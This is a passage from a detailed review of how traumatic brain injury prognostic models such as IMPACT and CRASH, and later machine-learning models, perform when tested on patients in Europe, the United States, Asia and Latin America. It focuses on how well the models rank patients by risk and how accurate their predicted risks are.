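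*Predicting 14-Day Mortality after Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (Roozenbeek, Chiu and colleagues, 2012) applied the IMPACT models to patients in New York State and counted deaths by day 14, although the models forecast death at six months. Rostami and colleagues give AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83 for the 2,513 patients in that study. The models can still rank patients by risk when the outcome changes in this way, because much the same patients are at high risk of dying early and of dying later, but the predicted percentages cannot be expected to match mortality at 14 days.

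By 2020, a systematic review had counted 91 validations of the IMPACT and CRASH models, Dijkland and colleagues report. The average AUCs, weighted by study size, were between 0.77 and 0.82. Calibration was "highly variable" and was poor in some subgroups, such as patients who had part of the skull removed to relieve pressure. Most of the studies were small, took their patients from trials or came from one country, which Dijkland and colleagues saw as a reason to test the models across Europe.

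In *Performance of IMPACT, CRASH and Nijmegen models in predicting six month outcome* (2014), Majdan, Lingsma and colleagues tested the models on 778 patients treated at 16 Austrian centres between 2009 and 2012. The third model, from Nijmegen, was much smaller and had been fitted on 700 patients at one hospital in that Dutch city. All the models ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.82 for unfavourable outcome and 0.82 to 0.86 for death. The Nijmegen model had the highest AUCs, but the small margin could be due to chance.

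All the models also predicted too many unfavourable outcomes. The intercepts were −0.35 for the IMPACT core model, about −0.51 for the IMPACT extended and CRASH basic models, and −0.74 for the Nijmegen model, even though Nijmegen had the most recent data. The IMPACT and Nijmegen models predicted slightly too many deaths. The CRASH model predicted too few, as expected, because it predicts deaths by day 14 and Majdan and colleagues compared its predictions with deaths at six months. Only 70% of patients were followed up at six months, so the size of these errors is uncertain.

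Rostami and colleagues tested the IMPACT core model on 635 patients admitted to Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden from 2008 to 2020. The model again ranked patients well by risk, with an AUC of 0.85 for death and 0.79 for unfavourable outcome. It slightly overestimated deaths, as in Austria, but underestimated unfavourable outcomes. They cite a Spanish study of 1,301 patients in which the IMPACT models also underestimated unfavourable outcomes. A hospital in one of these countries could not have corrected its forecasts by using another's adjustment.

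The Swedish team also complain that the models gave many patients a risk between 40 and 60%, which they compare to "tossing a coin". This is a fair criticism of the models' usefulness, but whether they transfer is a separate question. When a prediction of 50% is accurate, the predictors do not contain enough information for a more definite prediction, and recalibration with local data would not change that.

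### CENTER-TBI and TRACK-TBI

The two largest recent tests used patients enrolled between 2014 and 2018. Dijkland and colleagues studied 1,173 CENTER-TBI patients who met the IMPACT entry criteria, of whom 347 died within six months, and 1,742 who met the CRASH criteria. Yue and colleagues studied 441 TRACK-TBI patients who met the IMPACT criteria and 831 who met the CRASH criteria. Both teams applied the 2008 equations unchanged.

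| Model | Cohort | AUC, death | Predicted deaths | AUC, unfavourable outcome | Predicted unfavourable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT core | CENTER-TBI | 0.81 | Too many | 0.77 | Slightly too many |
| IMPACT core | TRACK-TBI | 0.81 | Too many | 0.78 | About right |
| IMPACT extended | CENTER-TBI | 0.85 | Too many | 0.80 | Slightly too many |
| IMPACT extended | TRACK-TBI | 0.86 | Too many | 0.82 | About right |
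| IMPACT laboratory | CENTER-TBI | 0.85 | Too many | 0.81 | Slightly too few |
| IMPACT laboratory | TRACK-TBI | 0.84 | Too many | 0.83 | About right |
| CRASH basic | CENTER-TBI | 0.86 | About right | 0.82 | About right |
| CRASH basic | TRACK-TBI | 0.90 | About right | 0.86 | About right |
| CRASH CT | CENTER-TBI | 0.88 | Far too many | 0.84 | Far too many |
| CRASH CT | TRACK-TBI | 0.92 | Too many | 0.88 | Too many |

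The models ranked patients by risk well. None of these AUCs is more than 0.01 below its value in the development data, and several are higher, most clearly those for the IMPACT predictions of death.

Comparing the CRASH and IMPACT models on their own patient groups is unfair because the CRASH groups include patients with a GCS of 13 or 14. Few of those patients die, so they are easy to tell apart from the severely injured, which makes the CRASH models seem better at ranking patients. Dijkland and colleagues checked this by testing each family of models on the other's group. The two families performed about equally well on the broader CRASH group. On the narrower IMPACT group, the AUCs of the CRASH models dropped to between 0.66 and 0.80, and their predicted risks were less accurate than those of the IMPACT models.

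The predicted risks of death were much less reliable than the ranking. For the IMPACT laboratory model, Yue and colleagues found an intercept of −0.79 (confidence interval −1.05 to −0.53), so the actual odds of death were a little under half the predicted odds. If the error were the same for every patient, a predicted risk of 50% would mean a true risk of about 31%.

The models seem to have exaggerated the risk most for patients with a low or middling chance of death, and less for those they rated most likely to die. A slope above 1 together with a negative intercept suggests this pattern, and the slope was 1.37 in TRACK-TBI, 1.20 to 1.32 in CENTER-TBI, and 1.32 to 1.38 in Austria.

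The same model was close to correct for unfavourable outcome in TRACK-TBI, with an intercept of 0.07 and a confidence interval that included zero. Dijkland and colleagues also found only small errors for this outcome. The raw figures support their suggestion that more patients now survive with severe disability. Among survivors, 28% were severely disabled or in a vegetative state in the original IMPACT data, 36% in CENTER-TBI and 37% in TRACK-TBI. Part of that rise must come from the CENTER-TBI patients being older and more severely injured, but the models already allow for age and severity.

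The CRASH results are more surprising because adding CT findings made the predicted risks much less accurate. In TRACK-TBI, the basic model had intercepts of −0.04 for death and −0.05 for unfavourable outcome, both close to the ideal value of 0. Adding CT findings raised the AUC by only 0.02 for each outcome and shifted the intercepts to −1.06 and −0.60. With an intercept of −1.06, a predicted 50% risk of death corresponds to a true risk of about 26%. In CENTER-TBI, too, the basic model was adequate and the CT model greatly overestimated the risks.

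This reverses the 2008 result, when the reduced CT model was better calibrated in the IMPACT data. Anyone who chose between the two versions based on that single external test would have picked the worse-calibrated one for these later patients.

The weights given to scan findings are the most likely source of the errors. In both TRACK-TBI and CENTER-TBI, midline shift had no significant effect once the other predictors were in the model, and neither did haematomas that surgeons had not removed. At least in TRACK-TBI, the American cohort, a real effect could easily have gone unnoticed, because only 74 patients died within two weeks and only 15 had a haematoma that surgeons had left in place. But the original weights were imprecise, and the errors were in the same direction in two cohorts on different continents.

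In Dijkland and colleagues' tests, the intercepts ranged from −2.02 to 0.61 and the slopes from 0.48 to 1.39. At the lowest intercept, a predicted risk of 50% would correspond to a true risk of about 12%.

### Severity, age and hospital

Yue and colleagues also divided their patients by severity, age and hospital, because an average can hide errors that differ between groups. They used the most detailed version of each model, IMPACT laboratory and CRASH CT.

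Both models predicted too many deaths among patients with severe and with moderate injuries. For those with a GCS of 13 or 14, the CRASH forecast of death was reported as acceptable because the interval for the intercept (−1.38 to 0.01) just included zero. However, the estimate was −0.68 and only nine of these 390 patients died, so the model probably overestimated the risk of death here too, but there were too few deaths to prove it. The model clearly overestimated the risk of unfavourable outcome in the same group, with an intercept of −1.35. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have had a true risk of around 6%.

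Age matters because today's patients are much older than the original IMPACT patients. Half of the original patients were under 31, and three quarters were 45 or younger. At least a quarter of the CENTER-TBI patients used to test the IMPACT models were 66 or older.

In TRACK-TBI, the IMPACT model greatly overestimated deaths among adults under 65, with an intercept of −1.00 and an AUC of 0.83. Only 43 patients were aged 65 or over, of whom 27 died, and the confidence intervals for this group were too wide to support any conclusion. The point estimates were an intercept of 0.28, a slope of 0.68 and an AUC of 0.68, which would mean that the model ranked older patients poorly and predicted slightly too few deaths among them. The data were even less informative about unfavourable outcome, because 38 of the 43 patients had one.

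The CRASH comparison had 99 older patients and gave somewhat firmer results. The CT model ranked them well by risk, with an AUC of 0.87 for death and 0.88 for unfavourable outcome, but it predicted too many unfavourable outcomes, with an intercept of −0.97. Its errors for death did not follow a straight line, so the intercept and slope cannot summarise them. Yue and colleagues suggest that frailty and existing illness, which neither model includes, may affect outcome more in old age. They advise caution in using the models for older patients, which is consistent with these results.

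Performance also varied between hospitals. At the five centres that enrolled the most patients, the CRASH CT model had AUCs for death between 0.83 and 0.97, but the intercepts ran from −1.81 to −0.67. These estimates are very imprecise, because the 74 early deaths were spread over 18 centres. If the intercepts were exact, a predicted risk of 50% would mean a true risk of 14% at one centre and 34% at another. Some of this variation must be chance, but readers cannot judge how much because the paper omits the size of each centre's group to protect the centre's identity.

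Still, the intercept was negative at all five centres, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone. The IMPACT laboratory model predicted unfavourable outcome acceptably at all five, but its predictions of death were clearly too high at three. Yue and colleagues think that differences in patients, surgery, monitoring and the withdrawal of life support may explain the variation, but their study could not separate these causes.

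### Have the models stood the test of time?

Dijkland and colleagues concluded that the models had held up, and the evidence supports them on ranking patients by risk. Equations developed from patients treated between 1984 and 2004 ranked patients on two continents in 2014–2018 about as well as they had ranked the original patients. Few clinical models have been tested so often by so many groups. The result also does not depend on the developers' own evaluations. Steyerberg, who led the IMPACT paper, co-authored the Austrian, CENTER-TBI and TRACK-TBI studies, but the Swedish team had no such link and found similar AUCs.

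All three IMPACT models and the CRASH CT model predicted too many deaths in both large cohorts, so "stood the test of time" is too generous a description of their mortality predictions. Yue and colleagues attribute the overprediction mainly to better care, including newer guidelines for surgery and intensive care and faster access to operations. That is plausible, but patient selection may also have contributed. TRACK-TBI excluded people with unsurvivable injuries outside the head and required consent from the patient or a representative before enrolment, so it may have missed some of those who died soonest. About 20% of its IMPACT group died, compared with 30% in CENTER-TBI. Such selection would cause any model to predict too many deaths, even if care had not changed.

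Dijkland and colleagues note that doctors are often too pessimistic about brain-injured patients, and suggest that doctors could compare their own expectations with the models' predictions. The models' errors matter for this use, because a doctor who relied on an uncorrected IMPACT forecast of death, or on the CRASH CT model, would be comparing one pessimistic estimate with another. The CRASH basic model would be a better choice for predicting early death, and the IMPACT models for predicting disability at six months, provided that the patient resembles those in the tests. The American data don't show whether the models are reliable for an 80-year-old.

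Adding predictors did not reliably improve forecasts. In both cohorts, the CRASH model without scan findings gave more accurate risks than the one with them, although its AUC was only 0.02 lower. A hospital with enough local data could correct the constant in the model with scan findings and keep their benefit, but without such data it would do better with the simpler model.

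## How the same models performed in Asia, Latin America and lower-income countries

About 90% of the burden of traumatic brain injury falls on low- and middle-income countries, but researchers have built very few models there. In *Systematic review of prognostic models in traumatic brain injury*, Perel, Edwards and colleagues (2006) found 102 models in studies published from 1990 onwards. Of these, 95 used patients from high-income countries, five from middle-income countries and two from low-income countries. Most used small samples, with a median of 319 patients. Only seven of the 66 newly developed models had what their developers called an external validation, and five of those seven were tested on patients from the same hospital as the original patients. One of the five was an Indian model, which its developers tested on 26 patients. Only half of the patients it predicted would die or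 be in a vegetative state had that outcome.

Most of the data still come from high-income countries. Pisică and colleagues tested the CBI-M framework in October 2026 with data only from high-income settings, which they name as a limitation. The CRASH trial is the main exception, with about 7,500 patients from poorer countries.

### Separate CRASH equations for richer and poorer countries

The MRC CRASH Trial Collaborators checked whether each predictor had the same effect in high-income countries as in low- and middle-income ones. Patients in the poorer countries were younger and had less severe injuries by coma score and pupils, although their scans more often showed damage. Even so, their odds of dying within 14 days were 1.94 times as high. The raw death rates, 21% in poorer countries and 16% in richer ones, give an odds ratio of about 1.4, so the gap seems to widen when similar patients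 are compared. At six months, the two groups did not differ significantly in unfavourable outcome, possibly because hospitals in richer countries kept more patients alive, some of them with severe disabilities.

Changing only the constant for poorer countries would not have corrected a single worldwide model, because some predictors also had different effects there. Age had a stronger effect in richer countries, because young adults had a lower risk of death there than in poorer countries, while older patients had a similar risk in both. A model fitted in rich countries would predict too few deaths among young adults in a poor country and about the right number among older patients. Raising the constant until the predicted total was correct would make the predictions too high for older patients and leave them too low for younger ones.

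A low coma score predicted a poor outcome more strongly in poorer countries than in richer ones. The CRASH team suggest that care may be worse in poorer countries, or that doctors in rich countries sedate more patients and so record low scores for people with less severe injuries. Closure of the fluid spaces in the brain and haematomas that surgeons had not removed predicted a poor outcome more strongly in richer countries, perhaps because better scanners made the diagnosis more accurate.

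The team therefore published eight equations, one for each combination of outcome, model version and country group. They warned that models from high-income countries may be inappropriate in poorer settings. Their online calculator takes the country into account, which the IMPACT models do not. For a 26-year-old in Argentina with a GCS of 11, one reacting pupil and no major injury elsewhere, the calculator's basic model gives a 10% risk of death within 14 days and a 24% risk of unfavourable outcome at six months.

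The equations for poorer countries had weaker support than those for richer ones. The team could not find an outside cohort from a low- or middle-income country, so they published these four equations without external validation. The two that use CT findings also failed a statistical test of calibration on the development data, although with thousands of patients such a test can detect small errors.

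### Japan, South America and Indonesia

Few of the patients used to build the models were Asian patients treated in rich countries such as Japan. In *External validation of the TRISS, CRASH, and IMPACT prognostic models*, Maeda, Ichikawa and colleagues (2019) studied 635 patients aged 16 or over with a GCS of 8 or less. The data came from a Japanese national databank that collected records from 22 university hospitals and major medical centres between 2009 and 2011. The patients' average age was 60, and 46% died in hospital.

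The models ranked these patients well by risk. For unfavourable outcome at six months, both CRASH models had an AUC of 0.86, and the IMPACT core and extended models had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.85. The team could not test the IMPACT laboratory model because the databank had no haemoglobin results. They also tested TRISS, a 1987 score for injuries of all kinds that combines age, vital signs and the severity of injuries throughout the body. Its AUC was 0.75, but this was for death in hospital, so the figures do not show which model is best.

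Maeda and colleagues conclude that hospitals throughout Japan should use the models for severe injuries. Their results support using the models to rank patients, but they did not report calibration, so a Japanese doctor still cannot tell whether a predicted risk of 60% is right. Missing follow-up would have made calibration hard to judge anyway. The team had six-month outcomes for only 512 of the 635 patients. Since they knew who had died in hospital, the other 123 must have left hospital alive, and they make up over a third of all patients who left alive. Among the 512, 77% had an unfavourable outcome. Among all 635, the figure could be anywhere from 62%, if all 123 recovered well, to 82%, if none of them did.

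The results from South America were weaker. *IMPACT and CRASH prognostic models for traumatic brain injury* covers 466 patients with severe injuries from the BEST-TRIP trial, which studied the treatment of raised pressure inside the skull, and from a parallel observational study. By six months, 38% had died and 48% had an unfavourable outcome. The AUCs were 0.68 to 0.78 for the IMPACT models and 0.64 to 0.73 for the CRASH models, and were higher for the more detailed versions. The predicted risks differed from the observed outcomes for both sets of models, and the researchers recommend updating the models.

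Trial entry rules may explain part of the poor ranking by making patients more alike, as in the IMPACT trials. The Japanese patients all had severe injuries too, so severity alone cannot be the reason. However, they were aged 16 to 98, and their outcomes varied widely with age. The outcome was unfavourable for 96% of those aged 75 or over, compared with 54% of those under 55. The South American study also defines an unfavourable outcome as a GOS below 3, which would exclude severe disability. Unless this is a misprint, the models were predicting a broader outcome than the one the researchers counted.

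A small Indonesian study adds little on calibration. In *The Use of Corticosteroid Randomisation after Significant Head Injury (CRASH) Prognostic Model*, Halimi, Fuadi and Alby (2024) applied the CRASH basic model to patients who had surgery at one hospital in Bandung in 2022. They could include only 74 of 112 patients, partly because records were incomplete, and only 11 of the 74 died within 14 days. The AUC was 0.84, but its confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 0.98, so the model's ranking of patients could be anything from mediocre to almost perfect. Scan results were often missing from the records, so the team could not use the CT model, and hospitals with similar records would also have to rely on the basic model, even if the CT model were better.

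### Opposite errors at two Chinese hospitals

*Performance of the IMPACT and Helsinki models for predicting 6-month outcomes* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2022) covers 607 consecutive patients with a GCS of 12 or less who had brain surgery at a military hospital in Wuxi between 2009 and 2021. The IMPACT models had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.87, but they predicted too many deaths and unfavourable outcomes. The calibration intercepts for death were −0.75 for the core model, −0.77 for the extended model and −0.90 for the laboratory model.

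The death rate in Wuxi was 28%, the same as in the IMPACT database. The models predicted a higher rate because the Wuxi patients were older (median age 48, compared with 30) and had worse scans. Large masses of blood or bruised tissue were present in 70% of Wuxi patients and 38% of IMPACT patients.

Surgery may account for some of the difference. In Wuxi, 87% of the patients had a decompressive craniectomy, in which surgeons remove part of the skull to give the swollen brain room. *Comparison of Care System and Treatment Approaches for Patients* (Feng, van Veen and colleagues, 2020) found that 89% of Chinese centres and 45% of European ones regarded the operation as general policy when other treatment failed to lower the pressure in the skull. It can save a life without restoring function. At six months, 12% of the Wuxi patients were in a vegetative state, compared with 4% in the IMPACT data.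 The models' errors were also smaller for unfavourable outcome (intercepts of −0.25 to −0.51) than for death.

But selection could also have lowered the death rate, as it may have in TRACK-TBI. Everyone in the cohort had an operation, and surgeons may not have operated on patients they thought were beyond help.

Chen and colleagues also tested a model from Helsinki, fitted on 869 patients, 60% of whom had large masses of blood or bruised tissue. For death, its intercept was −0.29, so its average predicted risk was closer to correct than that of any IMPACT model. The team attribute this largely to the similar case mix, although the Helsinki data were also more recent. However, the model's predicted risks of death were too extreme, with a slope of 0.73.

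Two of the differences that the CRASH team had found between richer and poorer countries reappeared in Wuxi. Age had less effect than in the IMPACT data, with an odds ratio of 1.5 instead of 2.4. The absence of any movement had much more effect, multiplying the odds of a poor outcome by 11.9, compared with 3.9 in the IMPACT data. Even the lower end of the Wuxi confidence interval, 5.7, is above the IMPACT figure. Chen and colleagues explain that ambulance crews in their region sedate and intubate few patients, so a patient who does not move is usually in a deep coma. National figures fit this explanation, since only 2.7% of intensive-care patients in the Chinese CENTER-TBI registry had a breathing tube inserted before they reached hospital, compared with 44% in the European core study.

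At a hospital in Zhengzhou, by contrast, more patients died than the IMPACT models predicted. An, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative analysis of CRASH and IMPACT in predicting the outcome*, studied 340 patients with a GCS of 3 to 12, admitted between 2020 and 2022. By six months, 40% had died and 66% had an unfavourable outcome. The models still ranked patients by risk very well, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.93. An and colleagues suggest that low coma scores, the make-up of the cohort and perhaps ethnicity explain the underprediction. Low coma scores are a weak explanation, because the models already allow for the motor score.

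The CRASH models ranked patients by risk well in Zhengzhou, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.88, but their predictions of death within 14 days were poor. An and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0. Lower scores are better. Since 22% of the patients died within 14 days, predicting a 22% risk for every patient would score 0.17. The CRASH models did worse, scoring 0.21 and 0.22. An and colleagues nevertheless call both families of models reliable.

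The paper also contains errors. It gives the AUC of the IMPACT laboratory model for death as 0.91 in one place and 0.89 in another. Almost all of its "best cut-off" values equal sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which measures how well a cutoff works. These values are not risk levels, so doctors should not use them as thresholds.

### The Chinese registry

Gao and colleagues enrolled 13,627 patients at 56 centres in the Chinese CENTER-TBI registry and analysed 13,138 of them, from 52 hospitals in 22 provinces. Wu and colleagues used the same registry to train the model they tested in Europe. The CRASH basic model could be applied to 8,351 patients. It predicted 1,116 deaths within 14 days, but only 544 occurred, an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.49 (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.53). The high-income version of the model had been about right in CENTER-TBI and TRACK-TBI. Gao and colleagues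 do not say which version they used. If it was the one for poorer countries, where early deaths were more common, the low number of deaths is even more surprising.

Better care since the CRASH trial is one possible reason, and patient selection is another. Nearly a third of the registry's patients came from another hospital, so they had already survived long enough to be moved, whereas the CRASH trial enrolled all its patients within eight hours of injury. The registry also covered only neurosurgical units and specialist intensive care, while in China many patients with several major injuries go to general intensive care.

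The way deaths were counted may also have made the model appear to overestimate the risk of death more than it really did. Staff recorded deaths only until discharge. This seems to match the CRASH trial's definition for patients who went home before day 14, but if Chinese hospitals discharged more patients who were close to death, the registry would have missed those deaths.

Gao and colleagues used CRASH only for this overall comparison. To compare hospitals, they fitted a new model that adjusted for age, sex, the type and severity of injury, vital signs and scan findings. They summarised the remaining differences with the median odds ratio, which is the typical factor by which the same patient's odds of death would be higher at the worse of two randomly chosen hospitals. A value of 1 means that all hospitals are alike.

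The median odds ratio between hospitals was 2.00 for all patients and 2.15 for those with severe injuries. With an odds ratio of 2.15, a patient with a 20% risk of death at one hospital would have a 35% risk at another. Lowering the constant in the CRASH model could correct the predicted number of deaths for China as a whole, but its predictions would still be badly wrong at many hospitals.

After adjustment, patients in richer provinces were more likely to die, the opposite of the pattern between countries in the CRASH trial. Annual economic output per person ranged from about US$4,100 to US$18,700 across the provinces. Unadjusted death rates did not rise or fall steadily with wealth: 5.5% of patients died in provinces below US$10,000, 2.9% in those between US$10,000 and US$15,000, and 4.9% in those above. Altitude was more strongly associated with death. Among patients with severe injuries,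 the death rate over time was about three times as high above 500 metres as below 100 metres. Gao and colleagues doubt that differences between hospitals explain these findings, because their analysis allowed for such differences. But with an average of two or three hospitals per province, a few unusual ones could still have had a large influence.

### National income, selection and follow-up

| Place | Patients tested | AUC | Predicted deaths |
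|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 22 hospitals | Up to 511, severe | IMPACT 0.81–0.85; CRASH 0.86 | Not reported |
| South America | 466, severe | IMPACT 0.68–0.78; CRASH 0.64–0.73 | Predictions and outcomes disagreed |
| Bandung, Indonesia | 74, after surgery | CRASH 0.84 | Not reported |
| Wuxi, China | 607, after surgery | IMPACT 0.79–0.87 | IMPACT: too many |
| Zhengzhou, China | 340, moderate or severe | IMPACT 0.87–0.93; CRASH 0.86–0.88 | IMPACT: too few |
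| China registry | 8,351, GCS 14 or less | Not reported | CRASH: about twice too many |

The best evidence that national income matters still comes from the CRASH trial, which enrolled patients in rich and poor countries under the same rules. When the IMPACT developers applied their models to those patients, the predictions were too optimistic mainly in the poorer countries.

Later studies do not show a consistent pattern by income. The IMPACT models predicted too many deaths in Wuxi, as they did in Europe and the United States, but too few in Zhengzhou. The CRASH models can also be too pessimistic in a very rich country. *Mortality and One-Year Functional Outcome in Elderly and Very Old Patients* tested them on 97 Norwegians aged 65 or over with severe injuries. About half died within 14 days, but the predicted odds of death were 2.65 times the observed odds, which corresponds to a predicted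 death rate of a little over 70%. The models predicted an unfavourable outcome for every patient, yet 28% had a favourable one a year later.

Death rates can be higher in a richer country. Among patients with severe injuries, 46% died in hospital in the Japanese databank and 20% in the Chinese registry. The Japanese patients were older, and hospitals in the two countries may discharge patients at different stages, so these figures are a poor measure of the quality of care. Even so, a doctor in a middle-income country cannot assume that a model from richer countries will be too optimistic. The hospital, patient selection and completeness of follow-up can each change the result, and none of these studies separates their effects from that of national income.

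In some places, though, existing models could greatly underestimate the risk of death. Weill Cornell Medicine's *Traumatic Brain Injury in Pakistan Linked to Poor Long-Term Survival* describes two studies, published in August 2026, that followed patients from two centres in Karachi for a year. Of 819 patients with moderate or severe injuries, nearly 60% of the moderate group and almost 88% of the severe group died within 12 months, compared with 9% and 30% in an earlier study from high-income countries. Of 602 patients with mild injuries, 14% died.

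The Karachi study measured outcomes and did not test a prognostic model. But the IMPACT core model gives a 35-year-old who reaches towards a painful stimulus and has two reacting pupils a 9% risk of death by six months. Some moderately injured patients would get much higher predictions because of their age or pupils, and the Karachi deaths cover a full year rather than six months. Even so, the model seems unlikely to predict a death rate close to 60%.

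Many of the Karachi patients with moderate or severe injuries died in the first month after leaving hospital. A validation study that stopped at discharge would have counted them as survivors, and could have judged a model accurate even if it predicted too few deaths. Longer follow-up is difficult where patients cannot easily return to a clinic, but researchers can contact them by telephone. *Long-term follow-up of neurosurgical outcomes for adult patients in Uganda* reports a telephone survey of patients from the national referral hospital a median of 18.6 months after discharge.

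## Whether machine learning and richer admission data transfer better than simple regression

The 2008 models usually rank patients well in a new place but often get the level of risk wrong. A more flexible algorithm might do better, and first-day scans and blood samples contain information that the 2008 models do not use. But a model that learns more detail about its own cohort can also learn patterns that do not hold elsewhere. In tests on new cohorts, flexible algorithms have so far improved little on well-built regression. Blood markers look more promising, although the main studies refitted their outcome equations in each cohort instead of testing one fixed formula.

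### Seven algorithms with the same predictors

Gravesteijn and colleagues designed their comparison so that only the algorithm differed. They used IMPACT-II, a database of 11,022 patients from 11 trials and four observational studies between 1984 and 2004. Every algorithm received the ten predictors of the IMPACT laboratory model plus blood sodium.

Three of the seven algorithms were forms of regression: ordinary logistic regression and two penalised versions, LASSO and ridge, which pull the weights towards zero so that chance patterns have less influence. The other four were:

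- a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates patients with different outcomes
- a random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random parts of the data
- a gradient boosting machine, the family of algorithms to which XGBoost belongs
- a neural network, which passes the data through layers of weighted sums

The team used internal-external cross-validation, leaving out one of the 15 studies at a time. In each round, they tuned each algorithm's settings, such as the number of predictors a tree considers at each split, to maximise the log-likelihood. This score heavily penalises confident wrong forecasts, so it rewards accurate risk estimates as well as good ranking. They then trained the algorithms on the whole database and tested them on CENTER-TBI patients with a GCS of 12 or less. The paper gives the number of these patients as 1,554 in one place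 and 1,375 in another.

| Algorithm | AUC for death, left-out studies | AUC for death, CENTER-TBI | AUC for unfavourable outcome, CENTER-TBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| LASSO | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Ridge | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Neural network | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Gradient boosting machine | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

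The gradient boosting machine had the highest AUC for death in CENTER-TBI, but it beat regression by only 0.01, which is well within the margin of error. The random forest ranked patients slightly less accurately than the other models, and its predicted risks were clearly too extreme. Its calibration slope for death was 0.85 in the left-out studies and 0.88 in CENTER-TBI, even though it was trained on thousands of patients.

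All the algorithms shared the main problem of the 2008 models, which was that they overestimated the risk of death. Their average calibration intercept for death in CENTER-TBI was −0.58, at which a predicted risk of 50% means a true risk of about 36%. More flexible algorithms could not have prevented this. Similar patients may have become more likely to survive after 2004, or CENTER-TBI may have enrolled people with better chances for reasons that the 11 predictors do not capture, and the older data would not show either difference.

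Some features of the study put the flexible methods at a disadvantage. The support vector machine was limited to straight boundaries because the team expected a curved version to need 21 days for one round of cross-validation. More than half of the haemoglobin values and over 40% of the glucose values and CT classes were missing, and the haemoglobin averages suggest that the two datasets used different units. The team filled the gaps with statistical estimates, which contain no new patterns for a flexible algorithm to find. Curved effects improved the regression's fit for death in 44% of the studies, so the straight-line assumption is not exactly right, but it was close enough that the flexible algorithms gained almost nothing by dropping it.

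### How much depends on the study and how much on the algorithm

Testing seven algorithms on 15 left-out studies gives 105 AUCs for each outcome. To find out why they differed, Gravesteijn and colleagues treated each AUC as a sum of four parts:

AUC = overall average + study effect + algorithm effect + remainder

They estimated the variance of the last three parts and calculated the share that came from the study:

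share due to study = V(study) / [V(study) + V(algorithm) + V(remainder)]

For death, the study accounted for 97% of the variance and the algorithm for 2%. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical difference between studies was about seven times that between algorithms (√(97/2) ≈ 7). The study accounted for 98% of the variance in the calibration intercept and 86% in the calibration slope. The algorithm accounted for 11% of the variance in the slope, mostly because of the random forest.

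A trial's narrow entry rules can lower a model's AUC even when its predicted risks are correct, so the 97% does not measure how badly models transfer. The intercept figure is stronger evidence of a transfer problem, because a model that predicts risks correctly would have an intercept near zero whatever the mix of patients.

Gravesteijn and colleagues acknowledge that more predictors might have favoured the flexible algorithms, but the databases had no others in common.

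### From Chinese hospitals to European ones

Wu and colleagues had 54 variables for each patient. The Chinese and European registries used the same data form, and only about 1% of the values were missing, so conditions were unusually good for transferring a model between them. But the patients differed considerably. Of the 2,804 Chinese patients with severe injuries, 20% died in hospital, compared with 33% of the 1,113 Europeans.

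XGBoost performed as well on the European patients (AUC 0.88) as it had in cross-validation on the Chinese patients (AUC 0.87). The table gives the European results for XGBoost and the other models.

| Model | Variables offered | AUC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 54 | 0.88 | −0.10 | 1.34 |
| Support vector machine | 54 | 0.86 | −0.21 | 1.19 |
| LASSO | 54 | 0.86 | −0.48 | 1.03 |
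| Logistic regression | 54 | 0.79 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| XGBoost | 26 | 0.87 | −0.33 | 1.22 |
| Support vector machine | 26 | 0.87 | −0.52 | 1.06 |
| CRASH basic | 4 | 0.82 | −0.49 | 0.92 |
| IMPACT core | 3 | 0.80 | −0.02 | 1.17 |

Ordinary logistic regression failed badly with 54 variables. Its slope of 0.15 means that its forecasts were far too extreme. With the constant a at zero, a predicted risk of 90% would correspond to a true risk of about 58%. The problem was unpenalised fitting more than regression itself, since LASSO is also a regression and, given the same 54 variables, it dropped 18 and reached an AUC of 0.86 with a slope close to 1.

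The fairest comparison is therefore between XGBoost and LASSO, where XGBoost led by 0.02. Out of 100 pairs of patients in which one died and the other survived, XGBoost would rank about two more pairs correctly than LASSO. Wu and colleagues found the difference statistically significant, but it is small compared with the differences between studies that Gravesteijn and colleagues found.

The paper also overstates the precision of XGBoost's result. It reports a confidence interval of 0.87 to 0.88 for the AUC in Europe, but a cohort of only 1,113 patients should give a margin of about 0.02 on either side, as it does for LASSO (0.83 to 0.88). The narrow interval probably reflects variation between repeated training runs rather than the uncertainty from testing on a cohort of this size.

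XGBoost's lead over both kinds of regression shrank as the team removed variables. The lead was still significant with 26 variables but not with six. With six, ordinary regression had an AUC of 0.84, which was already higher than the AUCs of the IMPACT core and CRASH basic models, so much of XGBoost's advantage over those two models did not depend on the algorithm. Wu and colleagues had also fitted their models to predict death in hospital, which neither of the older models was built to predict.

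XGBoost's predicted risks were about right on average but not spread out enough. With a calibration slope of 1.34 and an intercept of zero, patients with a predicted risk of 80% would have a true risk of about 87%, and those with a predicted risk of 20% a true risk of about 13%. The accurate average may be partly luck. Deaths were the rarer outcome, so Wu and colleagues gave them more weight in training, which usually pushes predicted risks up. Applying the model to a cohort with a higher death rate could cancel part of that error. In a country where fewer patients die, it might predict too many deaths.

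The model predicts only whether a patient will die before discharge. It does not predict disability or death by a fixed date. Its predictors include treatments, and draining fluid from the brain lowered the predicted risk, but Wu and colleagues caution that their model cannot show whether a treatment works.

The two studies agree that flexible algorithms have no real advantage when there are few predictors. Wu and colleagues expect a larger advantage from continuous monitoring, blood markers and images.

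### Neural networks that read the scan

The IMPACT and CRASH models use a few findings that someone reads from the CT scan, such as bleeding or a shift of the brain. A deep-learning model uses the scan itself and learns from examples which visual patterns are associated with a poor outcome. It could detect signs that the usual categories leave out, and its predictions would not depend on who reads the scan. But it could also learn features of the scanner or the hospital's routine, as the hip-fracture algorithm described earlier seems to have done.

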